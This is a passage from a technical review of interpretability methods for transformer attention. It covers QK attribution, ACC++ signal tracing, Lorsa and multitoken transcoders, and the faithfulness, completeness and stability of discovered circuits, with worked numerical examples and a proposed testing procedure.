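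To test this, the researchers edited the query input of both sets of heads in the "yellow" prompt, boosting one "red" feature and suppressing one "yellow" feature. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more to it, and the answer changed to "No", even when the edits were only moderately strong.

They then scaled the outputs of individual heads and found that a single head of either kind could change the answer. This doesn't explain why the heads attend where they do. Turning "No" into "Yes" through the concordance heads took larger edits than turning "Yes" into "No" through the discordance heads. One possible reason is that a statement must pass several checks to count as correct, so failing any one of them makes it wrong.

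The same heads distinguished 18+5=23 from 18+6=23. Here the query-side features represented numbers spaced 5 apart, and the researchers again saw no clear sign that the model computed the sum before comparing it with the stated answer.

### The same heads on other text

An intervention on one prompt can confirm a feature's role in that prompt without showing what the head does in general. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examined heads from Claude 3.5 Haiku across ordinary text, using an interactive tool that displays attention patterns and computes QK attributions for any pair of tokens.

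Luger and colleagues returned to the multiple-choice head and found no multiple-choice questions among its top-activating examples. In other contexts, such as sentiment classification and dialogue, its key-side features mark some content as relevant, and its query-side features indicate that matching content is about to appear. The head then copies what it finds at the marked position. The features differ completely across contexts, and those that mark relevant content are nearly orthogonal in the residual stream, but the head's key weights map them close together. "Attends to correct answers" therefore describes what the head does on one kind of prompt but is too narrow as a general description. Luger and colleagues think the head may have one general function, but they don't have a description of it precise enough to test.

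Attributions on single examples also don't show where a behaviour stops. Another head attends between the two tokens of a year, from "776" back to "1" in 1776. The attributions match features for "1" with features for the three-digit ending, which suggests that the head treats all years from 1000 to 1999 alike. But when the researchers varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only up to 1986.

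A third head tends to attend between places that don't belong together. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences, each listing five cities as belonging to a country, one of them wrongly. In 98% of these, the head attended more strongly from the country's name to the misplaced city than to any of the four correct ones. In a text about a trip to Zambia, this head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated word, "a". QK attribution traced the score to an Ivory Coast feature on the query side and a Zambian feature at "a", which the word itself would not have revealed. An earlier head had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written the Zambian feature at "a".

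Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" lowered the attention weight from 0.87 to 0.08, as the account predicts. But the median weight with 51 other African countries was 0.27, so a typical replacement produced about three-quarters of the drop. Only the remaining 0.19 is evidence of an effect specific to Zambia. Luger and colleagues believe they have isolated part of what this head does with places.

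### Signals that cause attention

Sparse autoencoders have to be trained, and their errors limit what QK attribution can explain. Another approach takes its directions from the head's own weights. The singular value decomposition writes a head's QK matrix as a sum,

W_QK = Σₖ σₖ uₖ vₖᵀ

in which each query-side direction uₖ has a partner vₖ on the key side, and σₖ gives the strength of the pair. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 such pairs.

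Franco and Crovella used these directions in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (2025). Their method, attention-causal communication (ACC), looks for the smallest set of upstream components, and the smallest set of directions, such that the head would not have attended to a position if those components had not written in those directions. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco and colleagues replaced it with a more precise version, ACC++:

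1. Choose a head, a destination and a source position that the head attends to.
2. Project the output of every upstream component onto each of the head's singular directions. Each combination of a component and a direction is one candidate signal.
3. Calculate how much each candidate adds to every score in the destination's row, and use integrated gradients to estimate how much it adds to the attention weight on the chosen source.
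4. Remove the candidates in order of these estimates, recomputing the softmax each time, until the weight falls below a threshold.

The candidates removed in step 4 are the signals. A name mover in layer 9 of GPT-2 small has 108 heads, 9 MLPs and the token embedding upstream, which together give 7,552 candidates. ACC++ searches the query and key sides separately. Removing a key-side candidate removes what the component wrote in that direction at every source position, so the scores of competing positions change too.

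The threshold is k/n, where n is the number of positions the head can attend to and k is between 1.5 and 2.5. With k = 2.5 and 14 positions, the threshold is 0.18. To trace a circuit, ACC++ starts from the components that directly affect the answer's logit and works backwards, applying the same steps to each head's attention.

#### Why the softmax matters here

The original method replaced the softmax with a linear substitute, the score at the chosen position minus the average score elsewhere. This can give credit to signals that barely affect attention. Suppose that three positions have scores of 4, 3 and −5, and that one signal lowers the third score from −2 to −5. The substitute is 4 − (3 − 5)/2 = 5 with the signal and 3.5 without it, so the signal appears to account for 30% of the first position's advantage. But the attention weight on that position is 0.731 with the signal and 0.730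 without it, because the third score is too low in both cases for that position to receive much weight.

Integrated gradients still give this signal too much credit, about 16%, because ACC++ raises all the scores together from zero and the third position competes near the start of that increase. The exact recalculation in step 4 determines when to stop removing signals but not the order of removal, so the selected set may contain more signals than necessary.

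The change makes the traced circuits much smaller:

| Task | Model | Nodes, ACC | Nodes, ACC++ | Edges, ACC | Edges, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Indirect object | Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| Indirect object | Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |
| Gendered pronoun | Gemma-2 2B | 121 | 8 | 806 | 7 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | 176 | 45 | 594 | 81 |
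| Greater-than | Pythia-160M | 78 | 43 | 177 | 88 |

The reduction in edges ranges from 50% for Pythia on greater-than to 99% for Gemma on pronouns. The smaller circuits agree with published reference circuits about as well as the larger ones. A small graph isn't necessarily complete, though, since raising the threshold makes any graph smaller.

#### What the signals say about indirect objects

Franco and colleagues had a language model describe each signal based on the texts in which it was strongest. They then tested whether a judge model accepted the description more often for those texts than for random ones. By this criterion, 63% of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M, and 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

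The descriptions add to the standard account of indirect object identification. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads write a signal at "Kelly" that marks it as the second item in a pair. An S-inhibition head writes a related signal at the last token, and a name mover then attends to "Kelly" because the two signals match. The key of an early name can't indicate which name will be repeated, which is why Wang and colleagues set the name movers' keys aside, but it can record which name came second, and the query can use that. When the indirect object comes first, the same name mover receives quite different query-side signals, and their descriptions are vaguer.

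### From a cause of attention to a cause of the answer

Step 4 of ACC++ is a calculation on one row of scores in one head. It shows that the head's attention weight would fall without the selected signals if everything else stayed the same. It doesn't run the rest of the model, so it doesn't show whether the model's answer would change. The answer might stay the same if the head copies little from the position, as some sharply attending heads in TabPFN do, if its attention moves to another position with the same content, or if later heads compensate.

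Franco and colleagues therefore also intervened on the signals while GPT-2 and other models performed the indirect object task. They ablated some subsets of signals and boosted others, and both interventions changed performance more than the same interventions on random signals. The residual vectors kept almost the same length, and the cosine similarity between the original and edited vectors was close to 0.99. Edits this small are unlikely to have changed performance by damaging the model generally.

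The result supports the signals as a group. Franco and colleagues write that signals "often" have a measurable effect, so some do not. A drop in performance also doesn't show that each signal acted through the head from which ACC++ traced it. To show that, an experimenter would have to remove the signal from that head's query or key alone.

Tracing also stops at MLPs. When Gemma-2 2B completes "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", ACC++ finds that the MLP in layer 17 writes a signal at "is". This signal causes a head in layer 18 to attend to "Dallas", and the head brings over "Austin". ACC++ doesn't trace what caused the MLP to write the signal, so it may miss the step where the model combined "capital" with "state".

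### Training a replacement for attention

QK attribution and ACC++ explain the attention of the model's existing heads. But a single head may perform several unrelated functions, or several heads may share one function. Researchers call this attention superposition, and where it occurs, an individual head's scores would be the wrong thing to explain. Several groups have therefore trained networks to reproduce an attention layer with simpler parts, much as a transcoder reproduces an MLP.

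#### Multitoken transcoders

In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues describe multitoken transcoders. An encoder finds features at each source position, an attention step moves their activations to other positions, and a decoder writes the result. Each feature has its own attention pattern, which is a fixed weighted combination of the original heads' patterns.

They trained 100,000 such features on one layer of an 18-layer model. When they restricted each feature to a single head, the network usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy, which they took as moderate evidence of superposition. Multitoken transcoders use the model's own attention patterns, so they can show which patterns affect a feature but not how those patterns arise.

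Jermyn and colleagues also trained pairs of query and key features to reproduce a head's attention pattern from the softmax of the pairs' summed scores. When each feature was a single direction, they found no setup that matched the patterns well with a reasonable number of active features. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the match they achieved, and adding others didn't help. They suspect that attention patterns may require features with several dimensions.

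#### Low-rank sparse attention

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces each attention layer with thousands of small heads, an architecture called Lorsa. Each Lorsa head reads one direction from the source positions and writes one direction at the destination. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 Lorsa heads replace the 12 ordinary heads in each layer, with 64 active at each token. Unlike a multitoken transcoder, Lorsa learns its own query and key weights, but groups of 64 heads share each set.

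In Llama-3.1-8B, six Lorsa heads bring the two numbers in "36+62=" to the last position, three for each number. For the first number, one head responds to values from 27 to 43, another to last digits from 4 to 6, and the third to last digits from 6 to 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions.

He and colleagues found the heads for such tasks with a form of path patching. They ablated one Lorsa head's output and let the change reach the model's output through the residual stream and MLPs, but not through other attention heads. This causally tests what a Lorsa head writes, but not why it attends where it does. It also blocks any effect the head has on later attention patterns, so a Lorsa counterpart of an S-inhibition head would score low. In early attempts, He and colleagues also looked for Lorsa heads that act on one another's queries or keys, but found none.

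Lorsa was trained to match the attention layer's output, not its attention patterns, so a Lorsa head could produce the right output while attending differently from the original heads. An explanation of its scores would then describe the replacement rather than the model. Testing for this requires editing the same features in the original heads' queries and keys.

The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, which includes He and colleagues, has since combined Lorsa with transcoders into "complete replacement models", which represent both attention and MLPs as sparse features. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lets users generate graphs from one for Qwen3-1.7B, after a release it dates to April 2026. Selecting a Lorsa node shows which query-side features, key-side features and pairs of the two contributed most to its attention. These are attributions, and the page includes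 no interventions that test them.

#### How much attention is in superposition?

He et al. report that about 25% of their learned heads are spread across several original ones. One that performs induction for the word "you" draws almost equally on two heads in layer 5 of Pythia-160M. A year later, Luger et al. say they know of no confirmed example of a feature spread across heads in a real language model. The disagreement is partly about what counts as an example. Luger et al. want a behaviour that makes sense only when an analyst considers several heads together, but both heads in the "you" example are recognisable induction heads, so they may just duplicate each other's work.

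They also point out that writing in a single direction splits some natural units. An ordinary induction head can copy almost any token, but Lorsa and multitoken transcoders need a separate feature for each kind of content copied, so one general copying rule appears as many narrow ones. The query and key sides in both methods remain high-dimensional, so they are no easier to interpret than those of ordinary heads.

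### Competition between positions

A full list of the terms in one attention score doesn't explain why a head attends to that position, because the softmax compares the score with all the others. Suppose that the text about Aunt Sally also mentions Bob, who isn't an uncle, and that the head's score for "Bob" is 3.0. Adding up the columns of the earlier table gives the contribution of each key-side item at "Sally", and the same can be done for "Bob":

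| Key-side item | Score for "Sally" | Score for "Bob" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of an aunt or uncle | 3.8 | 0.0 | 3.8 |
| First name | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
| Bias | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Error | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Total | 6.4 | 3.0 | 3.4 |

The first-name feature contributes a third of the score for "Sally" but does not affect the choice between the two names. The key-side bias cannot affect attention in this simplified setting because it adds the same amount at every position.

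The last column explains the choice exactly, because the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the ratio between their attention weights:

log(Aᵢⱼ / Aᵢₖ) = sᵢⱼ − sᵢₖ = xᵢᵀ · W_QK · (xⱼ − xₖ)

If the head attends only to the two names, the attention weights are 0.968 and 0.032. Removing the aunt-or-uncle feature from the key at "Sally" changes them to 0.401 and 0.599, so the larger weight moves to the other name.

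The analyst still has to know which competing position to compare. Kamath and colleagues compute attributions for every position, including negative ones, but have to look for important inhibitory effects by hand. ACC++ considers the whole row when ranking signals, so it avoids crediting a signal that raises every score equally. But it explains the weight on a position the head attends to, and may reveal nothing about a position that nearly received that attention instead.

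A head could attend to A when A is present and to B otherwise, by giving A a higher score. Luger and colleagues note that they would miss such a rule because they study one pair of positions at a time. Suppose that A scores 8, B scores 4 and ten other positions score 0. B gets 1.8% of the attention, so an analyst would have little reason to examine it. If the experimenter blocks the head from attending to A, B's share rises to 85%. Blocking the favoured position and recording where the attention goes therefore reveals fallback rules that attributing A's score would not.

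## Testing a whole circuit

According to a circuit explanation, the circuit's components produce the behaviour together. Testing a single head or connection cannot confirm this, so researchers patch everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the behaviour remains. If most of it remains, that supports the choice of components, but gives much less support to the explanation of why the heads attend where they do, because those heads recompute their attention patterns during the test.

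### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, define a circuit's faithfulness as

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is a measure of the behaviour, usually the logit difference. M is the full model, C is the circuit with everything else patched, and ∅ is the model with every component patched. If the logit difference is 3.5 for the full model, −0.5 for the fully patched model and 2.9 for the circuit, the faithfulness is 3.4 / 4.0 = 0.85. A circuit with a logit difference of 4.5 would score 1.25, which is a worse match to the model than a score of 1.

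A faithful circuit should also reproduce the model's mistakes, since the standard is the model's own behaviour. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) points out that a circuit that answers correctly where the model errs may leave out whatever determined the model's choice. Agreement on any one prompt is weak evidence. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) explains that adding edges can bring a circuit closer to the model overall while moving its output on a particular prompt further from the model's.

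Completeness means that the circuit includes everything that contributes to the behaviour. In the original IOI study, Wang and colleagues called a circuit complete if removing any subset of its components had the same effect on the circuit as on the full model. The IOI circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so an experimenter can test only a sample. Many later studies use a simpler test, which is to patch the circuit's components in the full model and check that the behaviour disappears.

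*MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) combined this simpler test with a control for circuit size. Khadka trained a program to prune GPT-2 small's edges and applied it to seven behaviours that weren't in its training data. Removing the resulting circuits eliminated almost all of each behaviour, and random circuits of the same size preserved almost none of it.

Minimality means that the circuit has no unnecessary parts. Wang and colleagues counted a component as necessary if removing it mattered after they had removed some set of other components. If no other components were removed first, a backup head would look unnecessary because the head it backs up would still be working.

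### How a circuit is run

In the usual test, the experimenter runs the model on the clean prompt and corrupts every edge outside the circuit. Write zᵤ for the output of a sender u in this run and zᵤ′ for its output in the corrupted run. A component's input is then

input = Σ zᵤ (edges in the circuit) + Σ zᵤ′ (edges outside it)

As Hanna and colleagues note, the sender computes zᵤ during the test, from an input that may be partly corrupted, rather than reusing its output from the clean run. An attention head in the circuit therefore computes new queries, keys and values, and a new attention pattern.

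A circuit made of nodes keeps every connection between its components. If it contains an S-inhibition head and a name mover, the first can affect the second's queries, keys and values, regardless of which of these the explanation mentions. A circuit made of edges can be more specific, but only if each head has separate query, key and value inputs. If each head has a single input, keeping an edge for its effect on the values also keeps its effect on the attention pattern.

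Treating a head's queries, keys and values as separate inputs lets the test check some claims about attention. If a circuit contains none of the edges into a head's queries and keys, the head has the same attention pattern as in the corrupted run. A high score then shows that the behaviour doesn't need the head's clean pattern. If the circuit contains query edges, the score depends on the information they carry but doesn't show what that information is.

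### How patching choices change the score

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two patched their models in the same way. They then retested the IOI circuit, which originally retained 87% of the model's logit difference. Patching edges instead of nodes raised this percentage. Patching at every token, or using values from individual prompts instead of averages, lowered it. Some combinations of these choices gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. The combination closest to the original explanation, which patched edges at specific tokens, had a median score well above 100%.

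Even the order of averaging and dividing matters. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 85%, but averaging the percentages for each prompt (75% and 500%) gives 288%.

The choice of ablation can change the task that the circuit has to perform. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer that outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One edge carries information about token positions to an attention head, and this information is the same for every prompt. Patching the edge with its value from another prompt therefore changes nothing, so a circuit search can leave the edge out. Setting the edge to zero removes the information, so the circuit has to include it. A circuit found by patching can thus omit an edge that a head depends on, as long as the patched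 value carries the same information.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether faithfulness identifies the better of two circuits. They ran four search methods on four tasks in pretrained language models and compared pairs of equal-sized circuits found by the same method. They measured faithfulness by how closely a circuit's output probabilities matched the model's on 100 prompts. On 100 other prompts, they measured how often the circuit gave the model's answer or, for the greater-than task, a valid year. When they patched in values from other prompts, the more faithful circuit did worse on the second measure in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method.

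Most of these reversals are small. The worse circuit lost 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points on average, or one to two prompts in 100, so some reversals may be noise. Zeroing the excluded signals caused more serious errors. Among altered versions of the known greater-than circuit, it ranked the worse circuit higher in 53.4% of pairs, with an average loss of 25.5 percentage points.

Geng and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the altered inputs that a circuit's components receive. They took 100 pairs with a reversal on both sets of prompts, left the circuits unchanged, and restored some of the excluded signals to their values in the intact model. For each pair, they tried up to 50 random selections of signals. In 96 pairs, at least one selection corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of signals was enough, and these were typically the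 excluded inputs to a single component.

This is good evidence that the altered inputs contribute to the reversals, but it doesn't show how many reversals involve attention patterns, because the study doesn't separate query and key inputs from value inputs. The circuits are also judged by a standard taken from a patched run, so the circuit that scores better may not be closer to what the intact model does.

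### What the benchmark measures

Mueller and colleagues' Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark fixes the prompts, the corruptions and the measure, so that search methods are at least compared on the same test. It scores circuits containing from 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges and summarises the results in two numbers. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the average faithfulness across sizes, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the average distance from a faithfulness of 1, so 0 is best. If two equally weighted circuits score 0.5 and 1.5, their CPR is 1.0 but their CMD is 0.5.

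*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a competition on the benchmark. The table shows IOI scores for selected methods, and the last two rows are competition entries.

| Method | GPT-2 small, CPR | GPT-2 small, CMD | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, CPR | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching of nodes | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
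| EAP | 1.20 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG | 1.85 | 0.03 | 1.63 | 0.02 |
| Exact edge patching | 2.30 | 0.02 | 1.21 | 0.49 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 2.43 | 0.03 | 1.88 | 0.02 |
| Bootstrapped edge selection | 1.89 | 0.02 | 1.71 | 0.01 |

The hybrid ensemble averages the scores from three gradient methods and a learned edge mask. Bootstrapped edge selection discards edges whose effect changes sign across resamples of the data. Node methods do badly in part because the benchmark counts each node as all of its outgoing edges, which makes a small node circuit almost impossible.

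Exact patching does well on GPT-2 small but poorly on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow, but they also point out that it measures each edge separately, while testing a circuit removes thousands of edges at once.

CPR and CMD are both biased measures of how well a circuit explains a model. The hybrid ensemble's CPR of 2.43 on GPT-2 small means that its circuits produce, on average, more than twice the full model's effect. They contain components that favour the answer, but they don't behave like the model. CMD penalises this, but Edin and colleagues object that it also penalises a method for correctly finding components that oppose the answer, because including those components in a small circuit lowers its faithfulness.

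### When two heads can each supply the answer

Testing edges one at a time is especially misleading when a model has redundant routes. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) classifies how several senders can affect one receiver as AND, OR and ADDER gates. If two heads can each supply the answer, they form an OR gate. The table gives the receiver's effect on the output for each combination of clean and corrupted heads.

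| Head 1 | Head 2 | OR | AND | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean | Corrupted | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Corrupted | Clean | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Clean | Clean | 1 | 1 | 2 |

As in Heimersheim and Nanda's example, noising (corrupting one head in the bottom row) misses the OR heads, and denoising (restoring one head in the top row) misses the AND heads. Both find the ADDER heads. Chen and colleagues therefore search with both methods and label an edge AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do.

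The gates also show why a faithful circuit can be incomplete. A circuit needs only one of the two OR heads to reproduce the answer. But if an experimenter removes that head from both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails, while the model still works because it has the other head. To be faithful, a circuit needs every edge of each AND and ADDER gate and one edge of each OR gate. To pass the simpler completeness test, it needs every OR and ADDER edge but only one edge of each AND gate, because removing that edge breaks the gate.

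A search that removes edges one by one, such as ACDC, keeps at least one of the OR edges. A gradient method that ranks all edges at once can score both near zero and leave both out, so the circuit no longer produces the answer.

Chen and colleagues checked their labels on IOI in GPT-2 small by removing one or two edges from the same gate. Removing two edges did about as much damage as removing one for AND gates, and considerably more for ADDER gates. Removing one OR edge did little damage. The labels depend on the search's thresholds. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising one, some ADDER edges are labelled AND, so they keep the two circuits about the same size.

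With attention, an edge's gate label can depend on the threshold. In the earlier example with four S-inhibition heads, corrupting one head's query edge in the clean run lowers the attention to Mary by 0.029, while restoring one head's query edge in the corrupted run raises it by 0.231. With a threshold of 0.1, only denoising finds the edge, so it counts as part of an OR gate. With a threshold of 0.02, both noising and denoising find it, so it counts as part of an ADDER.

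### Do repeated searches find the same circuit?

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) treats a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often close to half its mean even with exact patching, and it often exceeded the mean with EAP's estimates.

They compared circuits by their Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Across three models and three tasks, the average was 0.56 when they resampled the same prompts with replacement, 0.79 for newly generated datasets and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts. They tentatively suggest requiring an average of at least 0.8 over at least 100 resamples before calling a circuit stable.

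Changing the method's settings had a larger effect, with some overlaps below 0.1. But the circuits in these comparisons were small and often poor. For IOI in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, they had 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. Low overlap between circuits that don't reproduce the behaviour is weak evidence of how stable a good circuit would be. Méloux and colleagues also caution that instability doesn't prove that several circuits explain the behaviour equally well, because small samples or approximation errors may cause some of it.

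In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) varied seven settings at once on IOI in GPT-2 small, using only options from published code. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a usable circuit, and the median pair of circuits shared 4% of its edges. The overlap is low partly because a third of the circuits had only 10 edges, and so could overlap by at most 5% with a circuit of the median size, 200 edges.

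In a fairer comparison, between circuits of the same size, pairs disagreed 27% of the time about whether the behaviour depended mainly on early, middle or late layers, compared with 38% for random circuits. The searches do find something real, but two analysts who each studied a different circuit would have a substantial chance of reaching different conclusions.

Other results are more encouraging. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) traced circuits for rating tasks and then reworded the instructions. In one task on Qwen2.5-7B, the circuits from the original and reworded prompts overlapped by 74.9%, slightly more than the 65–70% between circuits from two halves of the same data. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested whether circuits transfer between variants of a task, and found that transfer failed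 in both directions for 7 of 136 pairs.

One response is to keep only the components that a search selects reliably. *Certified Circuits* (2026) does this for image models by repeating the search with random parts of the data deleted. Circuits from independent runs on 100 image classes had an average overlap of 0.973. But the selection rule itself makes the circuits stable, so this overlap isn't evidence that they are correct.

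#### A method based on paraphrases

In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang and colleagues propose a way to find circuits without corrupted prompts. For each of 100 examples of a task, they write five paraphrases and average the gradients of the task loss with respect to the model's weights. They use a singular value decomposition to find the main directions the gradients share within each layer, and score each head by its contribution to those directions. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the ten highest-scoring heads all belonged to the known 26-head circuit, which matches EAP-IG's result.

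To check that the paraphrases share a signal, they divided the typical distance between gradients for paraphrases of one example by the distance between the average gradients for different examples. The ratio ranged from 0.13 for a version of subject-verb agreement to 0.81 for a task about coloured objects, and was 0.57 for IOI. Averaging therefore has much more noise to remove in some tasks than in others. These figures measure agreement between gradients, not between circuits found from different paraphrases.

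The method scores a head by its value and output weights, not its query and key weights. It can still find an S-inhibition head, because that head's output matters, but its scores contain no direct information about what determines where a head attends. In one place the paper describes its patching test as restoring the top heads, and in another as corrupting them, so it is unclear whether the test would miss AND gates or OR gates.

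### A faithful circuit with a wrong explanation

Even a stable, complete circuit with a faithfulness of 1 can have a wrong explanation. Suppose a name mover reads Mary and John, and head B writes a signal at Mary's position that raises Mary's attention score from 2 to 6 through the key, while John's stays at 2. Head A has no effect on the scores, but according to the explanation it lowers John's through the name mover's query. Both heads belong in the circuit for other reasons, because A raises Mary's logit directly and B also provides input to an MLP that the behaviour needs.

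When an experimenter tests this circuit by patching all other nodes, A, B and the name mover keep running. B's signal still reaches the name mover's key, because a node circuit keeps every connection between its components. The name mover computes its usual attention pattern and copies Mary's name. The circuit scores well, although its pattern comes from a route that the explanation never names. Two more runs reveal the error:

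| Run | Attention to Mary |
|---|---|
| Full model | 0.982 |
| Circuit, with everything else patched | 0.982 |
| Circuit, with A's edge to the query also patched | 0.982 |
| Circuit, with B's edge to the key also patched | 0.500 |

The faithfulness score depends on which components the experimenter keeps, so different explanations of what those components do would get the same score. To test an explanation, the experimenter has to patch the connection it names and record the attention pattern, as in the third row. If the pattern doesn't change, either the explanation is wrong about that connection or another route makes up for its loss. Pattern replay can then show whether the pattern affects the answer.

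An edge circuit with separate query and key inputs would expose this error, because B's edge to the key would appear in the graph. But it wouldn't reveal a mistake about what an edge carries. For example, an explanation of IOI that mentioned the S-inhibition heads' signal about the name but not their signal about the position would have the same faithfulness as one that mentioned both.

The standard account of IOI also shows that a circuit can score well even if its explanation is incomplete. The account leaves out the name movers' keys, but Franco and colleagues later found that these keys sometimes mark which name came second. The original test patched nodes, so any such signal from heads in the circuit would have kept working, and the 87% score couldn't have revealed the omission.

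A stricter whole-circuit test corrupts every route that the explanation omits, including routes between components inside the circuit. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested induction heads this way. A whole model usually has too many routes for this test, but an experimenter can apply it to the routes into one important head. The test can still miss a route that the explanation should have included if the corrupted prompt supplies the information that the head needs, as with token positions in Miller and colleagues' example.

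Defenders of faithfulness can reply that it was meant only to test the choice of components. This is a fair description of most of the work that uses it. Khadka states that the program automates the search but not the interpretation of what each component computes. Hanna and colleagues present faithfulness as the reason for studying a circuit instead of the full model, so the circuit still has to be interpreted. On this view, the mistake is citing a high faithfulness score as evidence for a claim about attention.

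Mueller and colleagues' benchmark makes the same distinction, with a separate track for testing what a vector represents. For multiple-choice questions, one hypothesis is that a vector stores the position of the correct option. The researchers replace part of that vector with the same part from a prompt that has different option letters and a different correct position. If the hypothesis is right, the model should choose the letter at the new position in the original list, not the letter that was correct in the other prompt. With the best method and layer, Gemma-2 2B gave the predicted answer 88% of the time on a set of school science questions. This is strong evidence that the vector contains the position, but the test doesn't identify which heads use it to decide where to attend.

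## Combining the tests on one explanation

A circuit can pass a whole-circuit test even if its explanation names the wrong connection. Narrower tests have gaps too, but an experimenter can cover many of those gaps by applying several tests to the same explanation. Starting with the tests that need the least compute reduces the number of compute-heavy tests to run.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists four results that together provide strong evidence for a circuit: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples. All four concern whether the components matter, so an explanation of why a head attends to a position also needs tests of that head's queries and keys.

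### Stating the claim link by link

A testable explanation names a sender, a receiver, the route into the receiver (query, key or value) and the content sent. Take the claim that an earlier head marks "Sally" as preceded by "Aunt", and that a later head, at the second "Aunt", matches this mark and copies "Sally". It has four links:

| Sender | Receiver | Route | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier head, at "Sally" | Later head | Key | The previous token was "Aunt" |
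| The last token, "Aunt" | Later head | Query | The current token is "Aunt" |
| The token "Sally" | Later head | Value | The name is "Sally" |
| Later head, at the last token | Logits | Residual stream | The next token is "Sally" |

The original prompt about Aunt Sally contains only one name, so a head that attends to any name would also produce the right answer. A prompt with two names is a better test: "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally and Nurse Emma. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". Three small changes to it should each turn the answer from "Sally" to "Emma", and according to the claim each acts through a different input to the later head:

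| Change | Names in the prompt | Last word | Input that should matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Aunt Sally and Nurse Emma | Aunt | |
| Exchange the titles | Nurse Sally and Aunt Emma | Aunt | Keys at the names |
| Replace the last word | Aunt Sally and Nurse Emma | Nurse | Query at the last token |
| Exchange the names | Aunt Emma and Nurse Sally | Aunt | Values at the names |

The measure L is the logit of "Sally" minus the logit of "Emma". The prompts align token by token if every title and name is a single token. Before testing the mechanism, the experimenter has to check that the model's answer changes in all three cases.

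### The procedure and its cost

The table gives the compute needed for one prompt pair in a model the size of GPT-2 small if the experimenter follows up 50 edges, five heads and two features. A backward pass counts as two forward passes.

| Step | Runs | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the claim | None | 0 |
| 2. Screen all edges by gradient | Clean run, corrupted run, one backward pass | 4 |
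| 3. Patch the leading edges exactly | 50 edges in both directions, and 20 random groups of the other edges | 120 |
| 4. Patch head outputs | 144 heads in both directions | 288 |
| 5. Split pattern from values | Two more runs for each of five heads | 10 |
| 6. Edit features only in the query or key | Three edits for each of two features, with other heads' patterns live and then frozen | 12 |
| 7. Repeat on held-out prompts | Only the selected edges, heads and features | 37, plus controls |

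Steps 2 to 6 take 434 passes, compared with 32,491 for patching every edge exactly in one direction. Step 7 takes 37 passes: two unpatched runs, eight patches for the four links in both directions, 15 patches for the outputs, patterns and values of five heads, and 12 feature edits.

The two unpatched runs in step 2 also show which heads' attention differs between the prompts. An experimenter should keep the query and key edges into those heads even if their gradient scores are low, because saturation can lower the scores of edges that matter. Zhang and Wang's Screen–Flag–Fix workflow can identify other estimates that need correcting.

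A study with thousands of prompts can benefit from measuring the errors of attribution patching in advance. In an example on GPT-2, Zhang and colleagues found that four components accounted for 80% of the error, and that a component's error tended to recur on other prompts. On factual completion, they measured the errors for attention heads exactly on a few prompts and added each head's average error to its estimates on the rest. This cut the error in the heads' average effects by 75% to 79%. They project that the savings will offset the extra measurements within a few thousand prompts. The correction applies to averages, so researchers still need to patch individual edges.

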